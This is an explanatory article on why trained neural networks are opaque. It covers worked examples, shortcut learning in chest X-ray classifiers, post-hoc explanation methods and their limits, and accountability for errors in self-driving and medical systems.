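# Opaque perception, classification and prediction models: real-time decisions and accountability for errors

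## What opacity means and why trained models have it

A model is opaque when people who see its output cannot learn, in terms they can use, why the model produced it. Many of the systems that recognise objects in camera images, sort medical scans or loan applications, and estimate who will fall ill or where a person will walk next are opaque. Most of these use neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers that an automatic training procedure sets. Engineers can print out every one of those numbers, but often nobody can turn them into an explanation that a driver, a doctor or a judge could assess.

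Philosophers discussed the problem before neural networks came into wide use. Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that bear on whether to believe its result. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, cites both this definition and a later one by Durán and Formanek, under which the person cannot access and survey the steps of the justification. Because both definitions depend on the person and the time, a network can be less opaque to its developers than to a driver, and less opaque after a year of investigation than in the two seconds before a collision.

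Müller traces the worry about opacity to the human practice of justifying decisions. An applicant who asks why a bank refused her a credit card wants reasons she can dispute, not just the chain of causes inside a computer.

### Three models in one car

A perception model turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as objects with positions and speeds. A classification model assigns an input to one of a set of categories, usually with a score for each. A prediction model estimates something nobody has yet observed, such as a person's path, an illness or a loan default. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) contrasts such estimates with plain ratings. Restaurant reviews score the food itself, whereas credit card history only indicates whether someone will repay a loan.

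A self-driving car can use perception, classification and prediction models within a fraction of a second. Suppose a car approaches a junction at 10 metres a second (36 kilometres an hour). Its cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, produce a stream of raw readings. The perception model turns these into a short description: an object 22 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the car's path, 1.6 metres tall, moving left at 2 metres a second. The classification model gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.73. The prediction model uses the position, speed and category to estimate that the object will reach the car's path in 1.5 seconds. The planner, which chooses the car's path, compares this with the 2.2 seconds the car needs to cover the distance, and the car brakes.

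Suppose instead that "cyclist" had scored highest. The prediction model would have drawn on how cyclists usually move, and might have forecast a turn along the edge of the road. The planner might then have kept the car's speed. The car would have failed to brake even though the prediction model and the planner both worked as their engineers intended, because each model passes on its conclusion and little of the information behind it. Some newer systems replace this chain of models with a single network that computes a path from sensor data, so there may be no label for an investigator to look up.

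### How training sets the weights

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum before passing the result on. Engineers choose the number of units and how they connect, but not the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

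Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. The procedure runs an example through the network, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the label people gave the example. The procedure then calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this process, called gradient descent, for a very large number of examples.

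*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how developers test a trained network on examples they kept out of training. If it performs well, they accept it and usually put it to use. If not, they change the settings and train again. No stage requires a reason for any output. De Laat compares this process to engineering, because most procedures take the best available step each time without guaranteeing the best possible model, and practitioners settle for one that is good enough.

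### A network small enough to check by hand

An invented network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output shows what inspection can and cannot reveal. The network scores the object at the junction as a pedestrian. Its inputs are the object's height divided by 2 metres and its speed divided by 10 metres a second, so a height of 1.6 metres becomes 0.8 and a speed of 2 metres a second becomes 0.2. Each hidden unit passes on its sum if the sum is above zero, and zero otherwise.

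| Part of the network | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit A | 1.5 × 0.8 − 2.0 × 0.2 + 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Hidden unit B | −0.5 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Output sum | 2.0 × 0.9 − 1.0 × 0.3 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Score for "pedestrian" | 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹) | 0.73 |

Suppose that this object is a training example labeled "pedestrian". The score should have been 1, so it is 0.27 too low. With a common loss function and a step size of 0.1, the output weight on unit A rises by 0.1 × 0.27 × 0.9, from 2.0 to about 2.024. The weight on height inside unit A rises more, from 1.5 to about 1.543, because its correction is multiplied by the output weight of 2.0. After all nine numbers in the network have been adjusted, the same object scores 0.78. The next example, perhaps a cyclist, changes the nine numbers again. A weight of 1.5 in a finished network is the result of thousands of such adjustments.

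Anyone can check each line of the table by hand, but no line is a reason for calling the object a pedestrian. The fact that 1.5 times 0.8 is 1.2, for example, has nothing to do with whether the object is a person.

One can explain more about a network this small. While both hidden units are above zero, the original nine numbers reduce to one formula for the output sum: 3.5 × height − 6 × speed − 0.6. Height counts in favour of classifying something as a pedestrian, and speed counts against it. A person can follow this rule, which makes the network very nearly an interpretable model, meaning a model built so that people can follow the steps that determine its output. But the rule doesn't explain why speed counts against being a pedestrian. To find out, one has to go back to the training examples, which might include hardly any people running.

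A neat rule of this kind may also be only one of many that fit the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on "exclusive or", a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They listed the parts of the network that could compute the function alone, then searched for ways to read the units in each part as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each. That makes more than 45,000 candidate explanations of one small network, and most of them contradict one another. They also varied the size of the network, and none of the networks they tested had exactly one such reading.

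It is uncertain how far this carries over to large networks. Networks that had to perform several tasks at once allowed fewer interpretations, so a toy task may overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues also accept that an explanation need not be unique to be useful, provided it predicts what the network will do and lets engineers change it. Such an explanation may satisfy an engineer, but a court has less reason to accept it when asking what actually determined a particular output.

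### What size adds

The formula 3.5 × height − 6 × speed − 0.6 holds only while both hidden units are above zero. If either drops to zero, a different formula applies, so two hidden units allow up to four formulas. Thirty units have more than a billion combinations of on and off, though not all of them can occur. A network that processes camera images can have millions of weights and takes in thousands of pixel values instead of the example's two inputs. Someone could still write out the formula for one image, but it would have a term for every pixel and might not hold for the next frame.

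A large network is harder to understand because a single unit often does not stand for one thing that people recognise, such as a wheel or a face. Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose one unit has the value "glare minus rain". A positive value then stands for glare and a negative value for rain, so later units can recover both as long as the two rarely occur together. When they do occur together, they cancel, and the unit has the same value as when there is neither.

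*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics for two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a cut-off at zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each. So the information can be present and usable inside the network even though a person who looks at a single unit's value will misread it.

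*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) provides some direct evidence from vision. It reports that many of the neurons it examined in a model that handles images and text together respond to several distinct visual features at once. Superposition as the general explanation is less settled, and Barez and colleagues list it among the hypotheses of their field. Engineers also can't simply extract the true features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of many units as a combination of a few directions. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found what the network uses. Some features may also have no name. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity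 of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) warns that features a machine constructs can track quantities without any clear meaning for specialists in the domain.

Stein and Raidl distinguish not knowing the reasons for a prediction from not understanding how the weights evolved during training, which they call learning opacity. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, each update depends on the results of earlier ones, and the path varies with the training data. Full access to the training procedure does not remove this opacity, and some of it may be impossible to remove without changing how networks learn. Their argument rests on a comparison with complex systems in nature, and it applies more to how a network is made than to how it is used. Investigators can study a finished network while its weights stay fixed, but they may never learn why training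 produced those weights and not others.

### Opaque to whom, and for how long

The arithmetic of learned models is only one obstacle to getting an explanation. In a 2016 article that much of the later literature builds on, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state agency withholds the model. The second is a lack of technical skill, where the code or formula is available but the person who needs it cannot read it. The third comes from the scale and character of learned models, and it persists even for experts with full access.

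These kinds of opacity call for different remedies. A disclosure order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a lack of skill, but neither helps much when a network's own developers cannot interpret it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) likewise notes that opacity may come from restricted access alone, and may exist for some users and not for others. Müller gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant "the system has decided" when it could find out the grounds. He calls this removable kind shallow opacity. The bank is using its power, and the model itself may be simple.

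De Laat reviews the arguments for keeping models secret: disclosure can expose private data, help people game the system and weaken a company's competitive edge. He partly accepts these arguments and concludes that oversight bodies should see everything but the general public normally should not. Another argument against disclosure is that many models are hard to interpret even when open. He treats this as a reason to prefer models people can interpret, even if that means giving up some accuracy when necessary.

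Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it but lack the skill or the time. There may be too many weights to examine, or developers may retrain the model every few weeks, so each review is out of date before it ends. A system is opaque in principle when no human can understand it, for instance because its layers have no meaning people can identify or because it rewrites its own program as it runs. They hold that virtually every system that learns from large datasets is opaque in both ways.

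The claim that large networks are unreadable in principle goes further than the evidence. Nobody can read one today, but that does not show that nobody ever will. Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models do and what people understand of them, and many methods for narrowing it. The dispute hardly matters to the person in the driver's seat, since two seconds are too short to examine anything, but it matters to investigators, who have months and need to know whether to keep looking.

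Critics of opacity may also be holding machines to a double standard, since people cannot fully explain their own decisions either. Müller replies that nobody demands full transparency. How much justification people demand depends on the stakes, and in courts and safety-critical work they demand a great deal from humans too.

### Scores, and three questions about an output

Many systems show a number beside their conclusion, such as "pedestrian, 0.73". This score ranks cases and may help someone decide how cautious to be, but it doesn't show which features of the object counted for or against the conclusion. In the small network, the score came from a formula that converts any sum into a number between 0 and 1, so the network would also return a score for a cardboard box in the wind.

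A pedestrian score of 0.73 can be read as a 73% probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 73 in 100 of the objects it scores near 0.73 turn out to be pedestrians, and likewise for other scores. Training does not guarantee this, so engineers have to check it on many cases whose true answers they know. Calibration is useful, but it does not ensure that a model can tell pedestrians from other objects. If 30 in 100 objects at a junction are pedestrians, a model that gives every object a score of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated there.

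A model's average accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in particular groups. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, quoted in Communications of the ACM, contrasted a model that is 95% accurate, with errors caused by random noise, with one that is perfect for white men but right only half the time for women and minorities. The second model is also 95% accurate overall if white men make up nine in ten of its cases. A calibration check on the whole population can miss the same kind of gap between groups.

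It helps to keep apart three questions that people ask about an output: what the system concluded, why, and what would have changed it.

If the car at the junction kept an event log, a time-stamped record of what the system sensed, concluded and did, anyone with the log can look up what the system concluded, which was "pedestrian, 0.73, in the car's path in 1.5 seconds". If the manufacturer stored no log or doesn't share it, that information is unavailable for reasons unrelated to how networks learn.

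"Why" is harder to answer, partly because people use it to ask for different things. They may want the rule that the model applied, the origin of that rule in the training data, or a justification for relying on it. Rich Caruana, also of Microsoft Research, described in the same article a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia. It rated patients with a history of asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the records was real, because asthma patients got care faster, but hospitals that used the model to decide whom to admit would have turned away people in serious danger. The rule was known, and the fault lay in what the data represented. If the same rule had been in a network nobody could read, the fault would have been much harder to catch, though opacity would not have caused it. Many tools offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model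 has given its output. However plausible such an explanation sounds, it is faithful only if it identifies what actually determined the output.

The question of what would have changed the output is sometimes the easiest of the three to answer, because one can vary the inputs and watch the result without access to the weights. In the small network before its update, the object stops counting as a pedestrian when its score falls below one half. This happens if its speed exceeds about 3.7 metres a second, which is a running pace, or if its height is below about 1.03 metres, roughly that of a four-year-old child. A safety engineer would want to know both limits before the car drove near a school, though knowing them does not explain why the network has them. With a real camera image, far more changes are possible, and most of them mean nothing to a person. De Laat notes that this kind of testing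 from outside takes a lot of labour and yields limited information.

### Accountability and responsibility

Explaining an output is different from being accountable for it. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A network cannot be accountable in this sense, because it has no conduct to justify and cannot be sanctioned, but a carmaker can be accountable to a court, a hospital to a regulator, and an army to a parliament.

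*An Interactionist View of Accountability* stresses that accountability takes place mainly after the event, and quotes a description of it that begins with establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility. Opacity can stall these first steps without necessarily stalling the rest. A company that cannot say why its network gave a child a low score can still say which tests it ran, what it knew about short pedestrians and who approved the release, because those are facts about its own conduct.

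Other obstacles to accountability are older than machine learning. Helen Nissenbaum described four in the 1990s: responsibility is diluted among the many people who build a system, everyone treats bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and developers refuse to answer for their products. De Laat adopts these four and adds opacity as a fifth. Several of these obstacles can be present after an accident, and it takes some care not to blame the network for all of them.

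"Responsibility" has at least three senses, and an error can involve one without the others. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. If the small network drove a car that struck a four-year-old, the low score and the decision to train on data with few children in it would both be among the causes. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and it depends on what people knew or should have known and on what they could control. An engineer who had seen the height limit and kept quiet would deserve blame, while one who had tested carefully and had no sign of it might not. Legal responsibility is whatever the law assigns. It can require fault, but it can also make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even when nobody deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that an opaque machine can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, which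 they call a responsibility gap, but even if they are right about blame, the law can still decide who pays.

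## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to it elsewhere. Some of the best-known examples come from chest X-rays. Images vary slightly between hospitals because of the make of scanner, the file compression, and the style of the marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left or right. If one hospital treats far more people with pneumonia than another, a network can score well by recognising the hospital. Caruana could read in his pneumonia model that it rated asthma patients as low risk, but an image network has no such readable rule, so researchers had to find its shortcuts by experiment.

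### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network (a model that passes small filters over an image) with about seven million weights. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

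The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
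| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The network's AUC was 0.931 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The combined score was higher because the hospital alone was enough to rank most pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. About nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, therefore gets about 73% of the pairs right and 2% wrong. The remaining 25% are ties, which count half, so the AUC of this ranking is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues added this check after outside reviewers had read their analysis, and measured 0.861.

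The difference would have mattered in practice. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the jointly trained network correctly cleared 71% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test, but only 23% in the Indiana test.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that the corners of the images, where technicians place a metal marker, contributed strongly to its predictions. Cropping out the marker would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The researchers later learned that the two used scanners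 from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

This evidence shows only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital to make its predictions. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When they strengthened the link between hospital and disease by setting the rate at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

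The figures for Indiana are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. Some of the gap in pneumonia rates came from labelling, because the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

### COVID-19 and a separate source for each answer

In 2020 several groups announced networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced the usual method in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their first dataset took its positive images from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cut from figures in scientific papers, and its negative images from 112,120 NIH X-rays. Any consistent difference between the two sources was therefore also a difference between positive and negative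 images. In an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek called this worst-case confounding and noted that the usual corrections fail when source and disease match perfectly.

The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because these came from one region and one research team. Performance again dropped on outside data. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This last result made it unlikely that the gap came from differences in what counted as a case.

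To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its importance to the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted side markers, image corners or the diaphragm. They then trained two image generators to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed markers.

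The strongest evidence came from editing the images by hand. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the odds of COVID-19 that the network gave the negative image rose by a factor of about a million, and the odds it gave the positive image fell by a factor of about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, few had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network could depend heavily on a marker, but not how often it did.

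Testing a network at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that also work there. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that recognises sex will seem to recognise the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify sex in outside images, and that the difference in patient positioning appeared in both datasets. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

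Other groups found the same problem in COVIDx, a popular open collection. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports that three networks had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx test images but much lower ones on images from other sources. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* attributes part of the problem to sharpness and contrast, which differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

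The fault came from how people had assembled the data, and the networks' opacity made it hard to notice. Nobody has tied a misdiagnosis to these networks. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, because doctors relied on laboratory tests. At least one of the systems, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but he could not determine whether the hospitals used it on patients or only for research.

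### Shortcuts in current models

Both studies are old and tested networks that were small by present standards. Newer models train on several large collections, often together with radiologists' reports, and still show signs of relying on shortcuts, though not always the same ones.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built an image editor that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray, and used it to test four existing models. Adding one finding to a normal image also raised the scores for unrelated findings. In the least affected model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the score for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. This suggests that the models partly detect whether a patient is ill in general. However, for most conditions, the editor also unintentionally enlarged the heart in 35 to 50% of images, so some of the higher scores may have been correct. Training on edited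 images reduced the effect and improved the AUC for five of six diseases on outside data.

Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can look for the tube instead of the collapse, and it will then miss patients who have not yet been treated. An earlier network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) measured corresponding AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812 for MedCLIP, a model trained on images and reports. The gap is much smaller, but the drain labels are doubtful, because the researchers looked at five images labelled as having no drain and found drains in three of them.

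A classifier can also still rank patients well at a new hospital while its decisions fail. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used NIH images to train the same type of network as Zech and colleagues. Its average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and it rose in Hanoi, where radiologists had labelled the images more carefully. But with the cut-offs chosen at NIH, the network caught under 1% of fluid-filled lungs at Stanford, down from 42%. The cause could be a shortcut, or a difference in equipment or patients.

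Müller and Berens (2026) compared remedies in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* and found that models relied more on a shortcut when the false link in the training data was stronger, much as in the engineered cohorts of 2018. The best results came from both rebalancing the data and training the network to represent the disease and the confounding feature separately.

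### How post-hoc explanations work

The saliency maps in the COVID-19 study are one kind of post-hoc explanation. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. A program runs the image through the network, then works backwards through the layers, multiplying the effects along each path and adding the results. In the small pedestrian network described earlier, height affects the output sum by 2.0 × 1.5 through unit A and by −1.0 × −0.5 through unit B. Together these give the 3.5 in that network's formula, and the −6 for speed is calculated the same way. In an image network, the program calculates this number for each pixel and displays its size as brightness.

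A gradient shows sensitivity, not contribution. Speed has the larger gradient in the small network, but the object was slow, so its scaled speed of 0.2 contributed only −6 × 0.2 = −1.2 to the output sum, while its scaled height of 0.8 contributed 3.5 × 0.8 = 2.8.

Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, gives these contributions directly. It moves the input in small steps from a reference, here zero height and zero speed, to the actual values. It then averages each input's gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that input. The two contributions add up to 1.6, the difference between the output sum for the object (1.0) and for the reference (−0.6). DeGrave and colleagues used a variant that averages over many reference images. Grad-CAM, which is common in medicine, is coarser. It weights the features in a late layer by their effect on the score and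 shows the result as a blurred heat map.

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network near one input. The best-known method, LIME, divides an X-ray into patches, hides a random selection of them and runs the network on the altered image. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the network's score from which patches were visible, with the images closest to the original counting most. Each patch's weight in the sum is its importance. LIME needs no access to the network's weights, but the sum may fit badly, and a different random selection may change the importances.

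Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The method SHAP treats features as the players and the model's score as the payoff. For feature i among n features, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those features. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what feature i adds to the score when it joins S.

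Take an invented pneumonia model with three features: a shadow on the lung, a Mount Sinai marker and signs of a portable scanner.

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Shadow | 0.30 |
| Marker | 0.40 |
| Portable scanner | 0.20 |
| Shadow and marker | 0.70 |
| Shadow and portable scanner | 0.40 |
| Marker and portable scanner | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The marker adds 0.30 on its own, 0.40 when the shadow is already present, 0.30 when the portable scanner is, and 0.40 when both are. The formula gives these cases weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the marker's value is 0.10 + 0.067 + 0.05 + 0.133 = 0.35. The shadow gets 0.25 and the portable scanner 0.10. The three values add up to 0.70, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.80. A doctor who saw them would learn that the metal marker contributed more to the rise than the shadow in the lung.

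The values in the table depend partly on what the program puts in place of each removed feature, because a feature cannot simply be deleted from an X-ray. Features that usually occur together cause further trouble. If portable scans nearly always carry the marker, one training run may produce a network that relies on the marker, and another an equally accurate network that relies on the scanner. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that under such conditions no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

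### Testing whether explanations are faithful

A heat map over the lungs looks convincing whether or not the lungs determined the score. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is w₁ and w₂, so it must change when the weights do. If a map stays the same after all the weights are randomised, it can't be showing what the network learned. The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels, and that network's maps should also differ from the original ones.

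*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's weights or the training data. Both methods alter the gradients as they pass back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps from methods that don't alter the gradients did change when the weights were randomised.

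The results of sanity checks for saliency maps depend partly on the images used. If a picture contains a single object, maps from a trained network and a random network may both trace its outline, so their similarity is weak evidence about the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each picture contains several objects and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed the checks on these tasks.

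In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the Grad-CAM maps met the minimum requirement of changing almost completely when the researchers randomised the networks' last layers. To test whether the maps could also warn a hospital about individual errors, the researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, for 303,768 decisions per network. On the convolutional network's positive findings at NIH, this measure separated correct from incorrect findings no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.484. The distance of the network's score from the cut-off had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the maps to the confidence measures never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, adding them made the convolutional network's error detector worse, because more concentrated maps were associated with errors at NIH but with correct answers in Hanoi.

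The maps can still be useful for research. DeGrave and colleagues looked at many images, noticed the markers and then tested their suspicion by swapping the markers. A radiologist with one patient has one map and no such test. In a randomised study that Chapagai and colleagues cite, explanations did not offset the harm that a biased model did to clinicians' judgements.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

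Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that if an attribution method is complete and linear, someone who uses its values to infer how a model behaves can do no better than a random guess. Better engineering cannot remove this limit. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, as in both worked examples above. It is linear if its explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the range of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way near the input and another way further off, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

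Suppose a model has one input, and its score is 0.10 at the reference value and 0.80 at the patient's value. Completeness requires the method to attribute the full difference, 0.70, to that input. But at the patient's value, the score may still be rising, or it may have peaked and begun to fall. The explanation is 0.70 in both cases, so a doctor cannot use it to determine whether a slightly higher reading would raise or lower the risk.

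The theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they fail on every network. If the model is known to be a simple weighted sum, the values give the correct answer. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete, and they do show the effect of a very small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first state exactly what they want to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. The marker swap was a test of this kind, in which the marker was changed to see whether the score changed.

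### Why rerunning the model takes too long in a moving car

Researchers can wait for thousands of runs, but there isn't time for that in a moving car. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second and one run of the network takes 10 milliseconds, so there is time for three runs in the 33 milliseconds between frames. A gradient map needs one forward run and one backward run that takes about twice as long, so it just fits if the computer does nothing else.

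LIME with 1,000 altered images would take 10 seconds, during which the camera delivers 300 more frames and a car at 10 metres a second travels 100 metres. Exact Shapley values for an image divided into 20 regions require a run for every combination of regions, and those 2²⁰ (1,048,576) runs would take nearly three hours. Programs usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but 2,000 runs would still take 20 seconds. The image editor of Cooke and colleagues needs up to two seconds to produce one altered X-ray on a consumer graphics card, the time in which the camera delivers about 60 frames.

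More hardware helps. If the computer could process 100 altered images at once without slowing down, LIME would need a tenth of a second, or three frames, for each object, and a busy junction may have twenty objects. The driver would also need time to read the result.

After a crash, taking three hours is not a problem. Investigators can rerun the network as often as they like with parts of the recorded scene hidden or altered, but only if the manufacturer kept the sensor data and the exact version of the network.

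### Interpretable models instead

An interpretable model avoids the extra runs because the steps that produce its output are also its explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. A simple explanation that agreed with the complex model on every input would make the complex model unnecessary, so any simpler account must be wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where. She also disputed that interpretable models are usually less accurate. For records with meaningful entries, such as age and previous convictions, short rules often do as well as complicated models.

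The usual reply is that images are different, because a single pixel has no meaning and no short rule over thousands of pixels will find pneumonia. Rudin and her colleagues answered with a network that classifies bird photographs by comparing their parts with stored parts of training pictures. They reported that it lost at most 3.5% in accuracy compared with ordinary networks. People can see which parts the network matched, but it still measures similarity with a learned, opaque calculation. Another approach makes the network base its classification on named concepts. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a classifier built to show what each patch of the image contributes, and its maps of these contributions did change when the researchers randomised its weights.

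A loss of accuracy on images from familiar hospitals may also be a poor measure of the disadvantage of interpretability. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, the network trained on balanced data scored 0.739 on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, while the network trained on the most unequal data scored 0.899. On images from Indiana, which were not in the training data, the balanced network scored higher, with 0.732 against 0.641. An interpretable model that loses a few points because it can't use a marker that identifies the hospital may therefore work better at a new hospital.

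Rudin's argument against unfaithful explanations is sound, but a faithful explanation does not guarantee a correct output. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in networks that average their last layer over the whole image, a basic kind of heat map is an exact rearrangement of the score. The map is therefore perfectly faithful about that last step, but it gives no independent evidence that the score is right. DeGrave and colleagues found that simpler models took shortcuts as readily as large ones. Interpretability makes a shortcut easier to find, but someone still has to recognise it as a mistake.

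### Looking inside vision models

Some researchers examine the network's internal parts instead of building a simpler network. In 2020 a group described curve-detecting units in image networks, and by 2026 others had looked for parts that encode shortcuts in medical networks.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a network that divides an image into 196 patches. It has 144 attention heads, components that control how much information the network draws from each patch. On one X-ray, a single head put 35% of its weight on a corner patch containing text. It favoured the same corner in 123 of 200 X-rays. When the researchers filled in the corner with matching texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those images and stayed the same in the others. The experiment showed what this particular component responds to, which a heat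 map of the whole network can't show.

They then disabled the same head in a version trained to diagnose disease. Only 10 of 200 diagnoses changed, and images in which the head had favoured the corner were no more affected than the rest. Disabling three suspect heads changed 20 diagnoses, again with no difference between the two groups of images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text signal in many places, so removing a few has no specific effect. Their results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the text hardly influences the diagnosis. The network was first trained on everyday photographs, where a head that responds to lettering would be useful.

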